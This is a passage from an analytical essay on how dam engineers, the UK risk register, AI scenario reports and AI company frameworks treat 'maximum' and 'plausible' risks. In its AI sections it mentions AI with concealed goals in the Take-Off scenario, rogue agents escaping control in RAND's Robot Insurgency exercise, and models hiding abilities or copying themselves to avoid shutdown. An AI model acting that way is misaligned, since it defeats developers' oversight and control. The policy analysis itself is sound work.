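*Evaluation of Earthquake Ground Motions* (Idriss, Archuleta and Abrahamson, 2018) warns that engineers often use "maximum magnitude" for the *average* size of an earthquake that ruptures a whole fault. In one widely used model, the true maximum is 0.25 magnitude units higher, and an earthquake of that size releases about 2.4 times as much energy.

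Idriss and colleagues also give a simple way to estimate the odds that the rule leaves out. The annual chance of exceeding the design shaking is the annual chance of the earthquake multiplied by the chance that this earthquake shakes harder than the design level. For the 84th percentile, this gives

return period = years between earthquakes / 0.16

If a fault ruptures every 200 years on average, the annual chance is 0.5% × 16%, or 0.08%, and the return period is 1,250 years. If it ruptures every 10,000 years, the return period is 62,500 years.

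| Average time between ruptures | Return period of median shaking | Return period of 84th-percentile shaking | Chance of exceeding the 84th percentile in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 400 years | 1,250 years | 7.7% |
| 1,000 years | 2,000 years | 6,250 years | 1.6% |
| 10,000 years | 20,000 years | 62,500 years | 0.16% |

Both the first dam and the last could withstand 84th-percentile shaking from the maximum credible earthquake, but the first is 50 times as likely to experience something worse. (The calculation assumes that only one fault matters and that it ruptures only in its largest earthquakes. Other faults nearby would make strong shaking more frequent.)

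The time between ruptures depends mainly on how fast the two sides of the fault are moving past each other, which geologists call the slip rate. If each earthquake releases 2 metres of movement, a fault with a slip rate of 10 millimetres a year takes 200 years to build up enough for the next one, while a fault with a slip rate of 0.2 millimetres a year takes 10,000 years.

### What dam regulators did with the odds

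When geologists at California's dam regulator calculated return periods for 30 dam sites, they found that the regulator's own standard varied widely. Fraser and Howard (2002) report in *Guidelines for Use of the Consequence-Hazard Matrix* that the median shaking near fast-slipping faults had a return period of only a few hundred years, while the 84th-percentile shaking in the Sierra foothills often had a return period of more than 20,000 years. They call it a misconception to believe that deterministic designs are inherently more cautious than probabilistic ones.

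The regulator responded with a grid based on the fault's slip rate and the damage the dam's failure would cause. Engineers use the 84th percentile where failure would be most damaging, though they may choose a lower level if the fault is very slow. Where failure would be least damaging, they use the median regardless of slip rate. The regulator kept the deterministic method and didn't set a required return period, partly because there had been "little serious discussion" of what it should be.

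When Idriss and colleagues wrote guidelines for FERC, they chose a return period of about 5,000 years and used it to set new slip-rate limits. The agency had been using the 84th-percentile ground motion for every fault with a slip rate above 0.1 millimetres a year, and the median for slower ones. Engineers now use the median for slip rates up to 0.3 millimetres a year, the 84th percentile for rates of 0.9 or more, and a level in between for the rest.

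This changed what some dams had to withstand. For a fault that moves 0.2 millimetres a year and can produce a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, their figures imply that the requirement fell from roughly a 1-in-22,000-year level of shaking to a 1-in-7,000-year level. The new rule never requires more than the 84th percentile, so some dams have to withstand only shaking with a return period shorter than 5,000 years. Near a fault capable of magnitude 7.5, the 84th percentile has a return period of 5,000 years if the fault moves 2.6 millimetres a year, but only about 500 years if it moves 26 millimetres.

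New Zealand's guidelines combine the two methods. They require dams whose failure would do the most harm to be designed for 84th-percentile shaking from the largest credible earthquake, capped at the 10,000-year level, according to *Supporting Technical Assessments*, written for the mining company OceanaGold. For a dam near the fault that ruptures every 10,000 years, the cap would lower the standard from the 62,500-year level to the 10,000-year level.

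### The case for the deterministic rule

A sensible argument for the deterministic rule is that anyone can look up the fault, the magnitude and the distance and check the result. A probabilistic analysis may combine millions of possible earthquakes, and its result doesn't describe any one of them. This is awkward for an engineer who needs a realistic pattern and duration of shaking to simulate how a dam moves. Idriss and colleagues list complexity and the lack of a single "design event" as disadvantages of probabilistic analysis, but they also explain how to identify the earthquakes that contribute most to the combined result.

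Poor data are a better reason to prefer the rule. On one part of the San Andreas fault in California, instruments recorded no earthquake much above magnitude 6 between 1900 and 1980. Extending the trend in those records to magnitudes of 7.5 to 8 gives a frequency about 15 times lower than the geological evidence of earlier earthquakes indicates. An engineer who trusted that estimate could have built a dangerously weak dam, but would have avoided the mistake by assuming the largest earthquake the fault could produce.

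This is an advantage when choosing how strong to make a dam, but there is still some chance of worse shaking. If the frequency is uncertain by a factor of 15, so is the return period of the deterministic design. Since the first and last faults in the table differ by a factor of 50, we could usually tell which dam was at greater risk even from data that poor.

### Probable maximum precipitation

For rain, engineers went further and claimed to be designing for a physical limit. But the National Academies roughly estimated in 2024 (as mentioned in the third section) that the annual probability of exceeding current "probable maximum" rainfall figures ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million.

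The figures vary so much partly because of how engineers produce them. They take a great storm from a catalogue, move it to the area that drains into the dam, increase the rainfall as if the air had held as much moisture as it ever does there, and adjust for mountains. The National Academies found weaknesses in every step, but moving the storm usually matters most. In July 1942 a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 millimetres of rain in four and a half hours, a world record measured in a mason jar. The "maximum" for much of the eastern United States depends on how far from Smethport engineers think such a storm could happen, so two experts who disagree about that distance can give the same dam quite different limits.

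The committee's new definition, based on a very low exceedance probability, also specifies a climate period, because warming changes the odds of heavy rain. The committee didn't choose the probability, which it considered a question of how much risk society will accept, but it did work out the consequences of choosing 1 in 10,000 a year. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, whose failure would probably kill people. If each had that chance of receiving more rain than it could withstand, about two would fail catastrophically every year (16,000 × 0.0001 = 1.6), which the committee thought the public would probably reject. Engineers had been using the same label for rainfall with a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, which would mean one failure in about 600 years.

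Rainfall records seldom go back much more than a century, so nobody can check a 1-in-a-million-year figure for a single dam. Looking at many dams together helps a little. If all 16,000 had faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure each year for the past 50 years, about 80 would have failed. The National Academies call the standard successful because such failures have been so rare, which suggests that most of the dams are safer than that. But we can't tell 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million using this record, since we would expect fewer than one failure in 50 years at either rate.

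### The reasonable worst case

The UK government's latest list of the most serious risks to the country, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. For each, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the government defines in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". An internal description of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, explains that using such a scenario for each risk prevents officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

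Officials then estimate how likely the scenario is, which the early reactor engineers didn't do. They assign it to one of five probability bands, over a period of five years for accidents and natural hazards or two years for deliberate attacks, because the threat of attack changes faster. The return periods in the table follow from the bands.

| Score | Chance within the period | Return period, accidents and natural hazards | Return period, attacks |
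|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Over 2,500 years | Over 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 500 to 2,500 years | 200 to 1,000 years |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 100 to 500 years | 40 to 200 years |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 18 to 100 years | 7 to 40 years |
| 5 | Above 25% | Under 18 years | Under 7 years |

A new pandemic scores 4, so the government puts its return period somewhere between 18 and 100 years. The guide is unclear about the size of that pandemic. In one place it assumes that half the population falls ill, and in another that "up to" half does. If the band covers every pandemic up to that size, it doesn't give an exceedance probability for the worst case, in which *at least* half the population falls ill. Such a pandemic must be rarer, perhaps much rarer.

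The government doesn't specify how unlikely a "highly unlikely" extreme is. The lowest band has no minimum, so a scenario can count as plausible even if its chance of happening within five years is well under 0.2%. Officials may therefore mean that an extreme is unlikely *given that* the event happens. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a pandemic has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and that one pandemic in a hundred would make 80% of people ill. Officials might exclude this version as too extreme. Yet its overall chance is 20% × 1%, or 0.2%, which is higher than that of any natural hazard in the lowest band. Planners would then prepare for some scenarios while ignoring one that is more likely and possibly deadlier.

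The government's partial answer, given in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register, is that the scenarios are meant to represent a wider range of risks and help planners prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital that can cope with a third of its staff absent is better prepared whatever the cause. But its preparations might not be enough if the worse pandemic kept two thirds of them at home.

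### Where a number changed a decision

In all four fields, people could describe something worse than the event they planned for, such as a burst reactor building or a bigger storm. Only the dam engineers claimed that nothing worse could happen. Calling the chosen event "maximum" or "worst" made it easy to forget the more severe possibilities.

Stating a number had its clearest effects at Skull Valley, where it first blocked a licence and then allowed it, and in FERC's earthquake rule, where it changed how much shaking some dams had to withstand. For rainfall, federal and state agencies still have to choose a probability. In Britain, the bands help determine which risks the government lists as most significant, but particular decisions are harder to trace to them.

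Numbers also let us compare two standards for the same structure. A dam near a slow fault may have to withstand shaking expected about once in 5,000 years, but rain expected only once in 10,000 to 10 million years. The difference may be justified, because water flowing over the top of an earth dam can wash it away within hours, whereas the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake cracked Austrian Dam in California without breaching it. But an owner who knew only that the dam could survive the "maximum credible" earthquake and the "probable maximum" rainfall would have had no reason to ask why one standard was much stricter.

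## AI exercises and safety frameworks that rely on "plausible"

The British government gives a pandemic a probability band, but its scientific advisers publish scenarios for artificial intelligence (AI) without one. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that ministries can use to test their policies, and places estimates of their likelihood "outside the scope". The Office argues that the future of AI is deeply uncertain, and that such uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". The Office still had to decide which futures to include, and it made some judgments of likelihood openly, although its argument comes close to calling the exercise probability-neutral.

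### Five British scenarios for 2030

The scenarios differ on six scales, each running from 1 to 5. "Distribution" means how many companies and countries can build or use the best systems, and "security" means how reliably the systems behave as intended and resist misuse.

| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
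| Slow Burn | Progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but cheap, open systems spread and so do cyberattacks | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | AI matches the average person at most mental tasks, and employment holds up | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI is equally capable, but unemployment rises to recession levels | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
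| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks and has concealed goals | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The Government Office for Science updated these from an earlier set, which it wrote in 2023 and published in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025). That set had five scales, and taking only the two ends of each gives 2^5, or 32, combinations. The team compared each end of each scale with the ends of the others and removed combinations that were "particularly implausible or incoherent", which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

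The Office dropped 19 combinations for being implausible or incoherent and eight because they lost a vote. Only the first group reflects judgments about likelihood, and a few judgments may account for most of it. Ruling out one pair of outcomes, such as very capable AI that hardly anyone uses, removes eight of the 32 combinations at once, and ruling out four pairs can be enough to leave exactly 13. Ruling out a pair is a claim about a conditional probability, in this example the chance of low use given very capable AI.

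In the earlier report, "plausible" meant that the experts consulted "generally felt these scenarios could happen". This is mostly the "possible" sense of the word, with the added requirement of coherence. But the Office also used likelihood to decide what to leave out. It put more radical outcomes in a separate list of "wildcards", which it considered "possible, but not likely" by 2030. One was superintelligence, an AI that keeps improving itself until it exceeds every human at every mental task.

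Take-Off now includes much of that wildcard. In the Take-Off scenario, AI systems doing AI research set off rapid, recursive improvements, and the resulting systems outperform experts at virtually everything. This is a change of degree, since two of the 2023 scenarios already had an early form of human-level AI, but it moves the Office's upper limit closer to an outcome that the Office recently called unlikely. The Office either thinks this outcome has become more likely or is now willing to include less likely outcomes in its scenarios.

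### The bounds behind the British scenarios

The Office describes the ends of its scales as the limits of plausible outcomes for 2030, not absolute limits. Like the supervisor who rejects 15% unemployment, it has therefore drawn a line using its own unstated threshold, t. The period runs from June 2026 to the end of 2030, about four and a half years. The table reconstructs what the Office's choices imply if "plausible" means "likely enough".

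| Outcome by the end of 2030 | What the Office wrote or chose | Bound on the probability | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is no more capable than in 2026 | Capabilities "will continue to increase" | Well below t | Stated in words |
| People use AI less than in Slow Burn | Slow Burn has the "lowest plausible level of adoption" | Below t | Stated in words |
| AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | This is the top of the scale and part of Take-Off | At least t | Inferred |
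| AI goes well beyond that | This is off the scale | Below t | Inferred |
| Many companies and countries compete at the frontier | Open Frontier includes this, but the market is "expected to remain highly concentrated" | At least t, but below 50% | Inferred |
| Every country supports the same safety standards | This is an example of a "low probability" shock, outside the scenarios | Below t | Inferred |
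| AI outperforms experts and stays reliably under control | No scenario includes this | None | No inference possible |

The bounds on the low side are the firmest. The Office explains that Slow Burn replaced the 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints" partly because AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". This is a judgment of likelihood, even though the report excludes likelihood from its scope. The inferred bounds are weaker. If the Office included Take-Off only because someone could tell a coherent story about it, its inclusion is almost no evidence of how likely it is.

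The last row shows that a set of scenarios can omit an outcome without implying that it is unlikely. The Office left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies, and it says that better futures are possible with the right intervention. It also concedes that very capable AI might coexist with low adoption, although none of the five scenarios combines them.

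The report gives no value for t. The same government's risk register includes accidents with less than a 0.2% chance of occurring in five years. If the Office applied a similar standard, the probability of Take-Off could be anything from a fraction of 1% to well over half, and the two ends of that range would justify very different budgets.

The level of capability also depends on which trend the Office extends. It cites figures from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, on the length of software tasks that the best systems can complete about half the time. Measured by how long the tasks take people, this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Elsewhere, the Office uses a doubling time of about seven months. In its two middle scenarios, which it describes as a continuation of current progress, AI can complete tasks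 that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Getting from 12 hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes just under four doublings, which would happen by early 2027 at the faster rate and by spring 2028 at the slower rate.

For software, then, the "continuation" may well be a slowdown. The Office's warning that these tasks are a poor guide to messier work is a fair reason for caution, but deciding how far to discount the trend requires judging what is likely.

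### A ministry supplies its own odds

Schneider predicted that people who received climate scenarios without probabilities would make up their own. The Department of Health and Social Care did something similar when it adapted the British AI scenarios. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the two in which progress slows. The department assumed high capability, arguing that "the strategic question is not whether advanced AI will exist".

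An AI slowdown can be a hard test for a plan that depends on AI. Suppose a hospital trains fewer radiologists because it expects AI to read most scans by 2030. The scenario most likely to hurt it is one in which the AI arrives late or doctors don't trust it. The department may have dropped the slower futures because it wanted the hardest tests, but doing so treated them as either too unlikely or too harmless to test, and they aren't harmless to a plan like the hospital's.

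Giving the five scenarios equal weight would be no better than it was for the climate scenarios. AI pushes unemployment to recession levels or beyond in two of the five, but this doesn't mean that such a rise has a 40% chance of happening.

### Four speeds of progress

The OECD published a more cautious set of scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It assigns them no probabilities and calls all four plausible because the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". Here "plausible" again means "possible", in the sense that a scenario qualifies unless there is good evidence against it.

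They also say that their list isn't exhaustive, so they haven't dismissed any other future as too remote. The five-step argument therefore barely applies here. But Hobbs and colleagues do report a rough ranking. They interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for AI performance in 2030 matched the two middle scenarios. Some also found superintelligence plausible by then, while others doubted that AI would match humans even within decades.

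The numbers behind the fastest scenario make the choice of severity easier to see. In that scenario, the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, and each doubling comes 10% faster than the one before. The table shows the growth over the 57 months from October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends, to mid-2030. It assumes that the first doubling takes seven months and that "10% faster" means each doubling takes nine tenths as long as the last.

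| Reduction in each doubling time | Doublings by mid-2030 | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | About 280-fold |
| 5% | 10 | About 1,200-fold |
| 10% | 16 | About 65,000-fold |
| 20% | Unlimited | Infinite by September 2028 |

The last row is a mathematical curiosity, because the doubling times add up to only 35 months. At 10% they add up to 70 months, so the same thing happens in 2031. But a small change in a technical-sounding assumption greatly changes how extreme the scenario is. Whoever chose 10% was choosing how severe to make the scenario, much as the Bank of England did when it chose 8.5% unemployment.

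The OECD and British reports also differ on the bottom of the range. Hobbs and colleagues think that in 2030 AI could plausibly be at about its late-2025 level. The British Office's lowest score means systems "substantially more capable than those available today", where "today" is June 2026. Some of the gap exists because AI improved between the two reports. The rest could reflect a disagreement about the odds of a stall, or only about how likely a stall must be to count as plausible. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, which worked on the British scenarios, is even vaguer. It calls it "plausible" that current trends lead to human-level AI "in the coming years".

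### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises in which players advise the president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of one exercise, Robot Insurgency, with 50 players in all. In the first half, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through the world's computers and have begun taking over factories.

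Smith and colleagues set the exercise 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology and politics had not changed much. They don't claim that the attack is likely. They chose a loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, although it is unclear how it would happen. Since they based the choice on severity, readers can't infer a probability from it, except that RAND presumably thinks the risk is high enough to justify two hours of an official's time. The attack kills 26 people, but RAND didn't rule out anything worse. Its reasons for choosing 26 deaths rather than 26,000 would concern how to run a good discussion, not how likely each toll is.

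Above all, the players discovered that their best response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for fighting around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They couldn't do all of these at once, so they wanted a better way to trace attacks. They also listed measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as stronger defences around critical infrastructure.

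Defenders of such exercises say they train people and expose gaps. RAND says it aims to find the questions officials would need to answer, the abilities they would lack and the plans they should write in advance. The British Office similarly says scenarios expose blind spots and challenge assumptions.

This defence succeeds when the finding is conditional, because the truth of a claim like "If this attack came, we could not tell who was behind it" does not depend on how likely the attack is. It also succeeds when the remedy is cheap, like a list of whom to call, or useful in many emergencies. Suppose that a team for tracing cyberattacks would cost $50 million a year and would prevent $20 billion of damage in a major attack. The team is worth the money if the chance of such an attack is above 0.25% a year. That chance includes any major attack that is hard to trace, even one by a government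 or a criminal gang, so an official can approve the team without having a view about rogue AI.

The defence fails for a remedy that helps only in the scenario itself. If the same $50 million paid for a system to shut down factories that rogue AI agents had seized, the chance of that event would have to be above 0.25% to justify the spending. RAND says its findings point to areas for investment, either now or when the need becomes greater. Deciding when to invest requires estimating how likely the crisis is and how soon it could come.

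Repetition may also affect what people believe. By October 2025, according to Girven, RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. In a later exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants responded to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had designed. Tversky and Kahneman found that detailed causal stories raise people's estimates of an event's probability, so a player might leave Robot Insurgency too quick to blame the next cyberattack on AI. Someone tracing a real attack should start from how often governments, criminals and AI agents each cause such attacks, which players can't learn from an exercise where the culprit is always rogue AI.

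### How AI companies decide which risks to track

Exercises usually end with a report, but AI companies use similar judgments to decide which dangers to test for before they release a model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will track a risk only if it is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". "Net new" means roughly that the harm would not be possible without advanced AI.

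OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a risk as plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Here "plausible" means little more than "possible". The definition has no time limit, and a pathway with a one-in-a-million chance would meet it. OpenAI therefore claims very little about likelihood when it calls a risk plausible, and it selects risks mostly by the other four criteria.

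Those criteria make OpenAI's omissions hard to interpret. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk when it revised the framework in April 2025. Disinformation existed long before AI and does its damage gradually, so it could fail two of the criteria even if it were certain to happen, and the change doesn't show that OpenAI thought these risks unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that other dangers, such as a model that hides its abilities or copies itself to avoid being shut down, went into new "research" categories. OpenAI may have put them there because nobody can yet measure them well.

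In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework applies only to specific, named dangers that meet all five of its criteria. This is a serious weakness. If each criterion let through 80% of the truly dangerous risks, and the criteria's errors were independent, only about a third of those risks would meet all five. A danger that nobody has thought of can't meet them, because it has no identified pathway, although surprises as a group may be quite likely. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, acknowledged this and set up a search for "unknown unknowns".

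Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used wording that refers to likelihood more directly. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten, Anthropic committed to mapping the "most likely and consequential" threats for each dangerous ability. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind looks for the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, then works out the least capable model that could follow them. Both tests require ranking threats partly by likelihood. Neither company claimed to be neutral about probability or gave a cut-off. Focusing on the main paths can also miss a large share of the risk if that risk is spread over many minor paths, as with the payments system that could break down in twenty unlikely ways.

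These tests have no fixed date such as 2030. In practice, the companies look ahead to the next model, so they assume whatever capability their evaluations find or nearly find. At that stage the burden of proof can change. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" abilities at the framework's critical level in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

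"Cannot rule out" is a more cautious test than "plausible" because it depends on the top of the range of estimates, as with the two-week payments outage. OpenAI's announcement therefore implies only that the chance of such abilities *might* be too high to dismiss. It also covers only what the model can do, while the chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether anyone uses the ability and whether defences hold.

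People easily lose this distinction when they repeat such statements. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4. It said it had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold but could no longer rule it out. A year later, the British Office cited that announcement as showing that AI systems had "been found" to substantially increase the risk of severe misuse.

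### What the law asks for

OpenAI (2026) published another document in May to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The two sets of rules treat likelihood differently.

The EU's AI Act explicitly includes probability in its definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that applies this definition to the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Under it, they write scenarios for each serious risk and then estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. They may give the estimate as a number or in words such as "unlikely". Words are convenient, but they can lead to the misunderstandings that Sherman Kent found among intelligence analysts.

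The code is stricter about what a company can leave out. It names four risks that every company must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that thinks one of these is remote has to say so in its estimate, where a regulator can question it. Harmful manipulation overlaps with the risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking three months earlier, which suggests how much a list can depend on the criteria for inclusion.

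California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", and it doesn't specify a time period.

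"Foreseeable" is close to "possible", since it suggests that a careful person could see how the harm might happen. "Material" adds that the risk must be important. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about what companies must tell their investors, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A court interpreting the California law need not follow that case, but if it did, there would be no single probability threshold. For example, if the court simply multiplied probability by magnitude and counted a 1% chance of 50 deaths as material, a 0.01% chance of 5,000 deaths would be material too.

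The minimum harm in the Californian definition also limits the reasons a developer can give for leaving a scenario out. It can hardly argue that 50 deaths are too few to matter, because the legislature has already decided otherwise. If the developer accepts that its model would play a real part in such an incident but still calls the risk immaterial, the remaining explanation is that it thinks the incident is unlikely.

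## Stating the odds when there is an adversary and no record

A developer who leaves out a scenario because it is unlikely could also say how unlikely it is. Most of the ministries and companies that write AI scenarios don't, and they have some good reasons. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate from, attackers change their plans when defences change, and a figure like 3% can look better founded than it is.

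### Belief without a record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can usually defend an estimate by pointing to past cases or to a theory of how the event comes about. Both exist for asteroid strikes. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and they call the remaining estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

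Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no frequency to look up. A probability for AI can only be a degree of belief, and people hold such beliefs whether or not they publish them. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, which have no reference class either. They also discuss Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called her view of AI optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Her figure is about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold near 0.015%. That threshold is a judgment about which numbers are high, not their estimate of the risk.

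Evidence can still change a degree of belief. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how analysts can start from experts' probabilities and update them with evidence such as tests of a new model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that even the absence of attacks with biological weapons is informative. If something has not happened in 30 years of stable conditions, its annual probability is probably below 10%, because an event with a 10% annual probability would have only a 4% chance of not happening in that time. That is a loose upper limit, and conditions are hardly stable when AI improves every few months.

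Knowing whose beliefs to trust is a harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score.

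The number is so large partly because the two answer different questions, which lets luck outweigh the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, it would take roughly a thousand. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about disasters that resemble losing control of AI.

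Legitimacy requires a government to give people reasons for restricting what they can do, and "our panel believes 2%" is a weak one. The more burdensome the measure, the more evidence the panel should publish with its number. But an official who dismisses a scenario as implausible is also relying on a belief about its odds, and the people the scenario would harm could ask for reasons too.

### Numbers that look too precise

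Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, was 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

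Estimates can depend as much on who is asked as on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The median estimate was about 50% for the audience and 5% for the researchers.

Publishing no probability hides even more than publishing a single number would. If two officials both call an AI catastrophe "plausible", one may mean 20% and the other 0.12%, and neither will find out that they disagree. Keeping their estimates private doesn't make them more reliable. Publishing a range would show how far apart they are.

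Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that after experts turn vague fears into numbers and publish them, policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. Giving a range doesn't prevent this, because readers can easily remember one figure and forget the rest.

### When the attacker can respond

Analysts of terrorism have argued about probabilities since well before the current debate over AI. The practice was already controversial when *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* appeared, in which Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended it. They used a formula that analysts also apply to accidents:

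risk = P(attack) × P(success given an attack) × consequences

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, disputed the view that there is "no fundamental difference" between conditioning a probability on what we know about terrorists and conditioning it on what we know about earthquakes. They argued that a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, can use the analysis to decide what to do.

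Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who expects strong defences against the top two, and doubts that the bottom two would work, will choose the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker read it. A different attacker, with no idea what would work, might try whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. That ranking would come true even if the defender had drawn it up at random.

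Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an unprotected target. The defender can protect heavily against B, cutting the deaths from B to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

On these odds the attacker should choose B, so the defender should concentrate on defending against B. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he switches to A. The table shows the average number of deaths.

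| Defence | Attacker can't check B | Attacker can check B |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Partial protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The probability that the attacker tries A is zero in the first case and 40% in the second, although A is no easier in the second. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn therefore can't settle on one probability. Brown and Cox recommend keeping the whole set of possible probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here means protecting against both.

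This is sensible if the defender knows nothing about the attacker, but it can be too cautious otherwise. Protecting against both saves more lives on average only if the chance that the attacker can check B is above 62.5%. The defender still benefits from estimating a probability, but now it concerns what the attacker can learn.

The objection therefore rules out a single fixed probability of attack, but experts can still state how likely they believe an attack is. Brown and Cox say that expert judgment isn't itself the problem, and that analysts can model what an attacker might discover. To give an honest estimate, experts have to state which defences they assumed and when they made it, because it can go out of date as soon as the attacker or defender learns something.

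Publishing a detailed ranking could also help an attacker choose. Officials can avoid this by publishing a bound for a whole class of attacks and keeping the breakdown confidential. If they publish the scenario, withholding the odds adds little protection, because the attacker can already see what they prepared for.

### Ways to state a belief

The easiest way to avoid false precision is to give bounds as wide as the evidence requires, such as "below 1% a year" or "between 0.1% and 3%". But bounds don't show whether an expert who says 25% has good evidence for that figure or almost none.

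Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a six-sided die to distinguish "Belief" from "Plausibility". Suppose you have seen three sides, and one has a star while the other two are blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 17%. The three sides you haven't seen could also have stars, for a total of up to four, so its Plausibility is 67%. The gap measures your ignorance. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 33%, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

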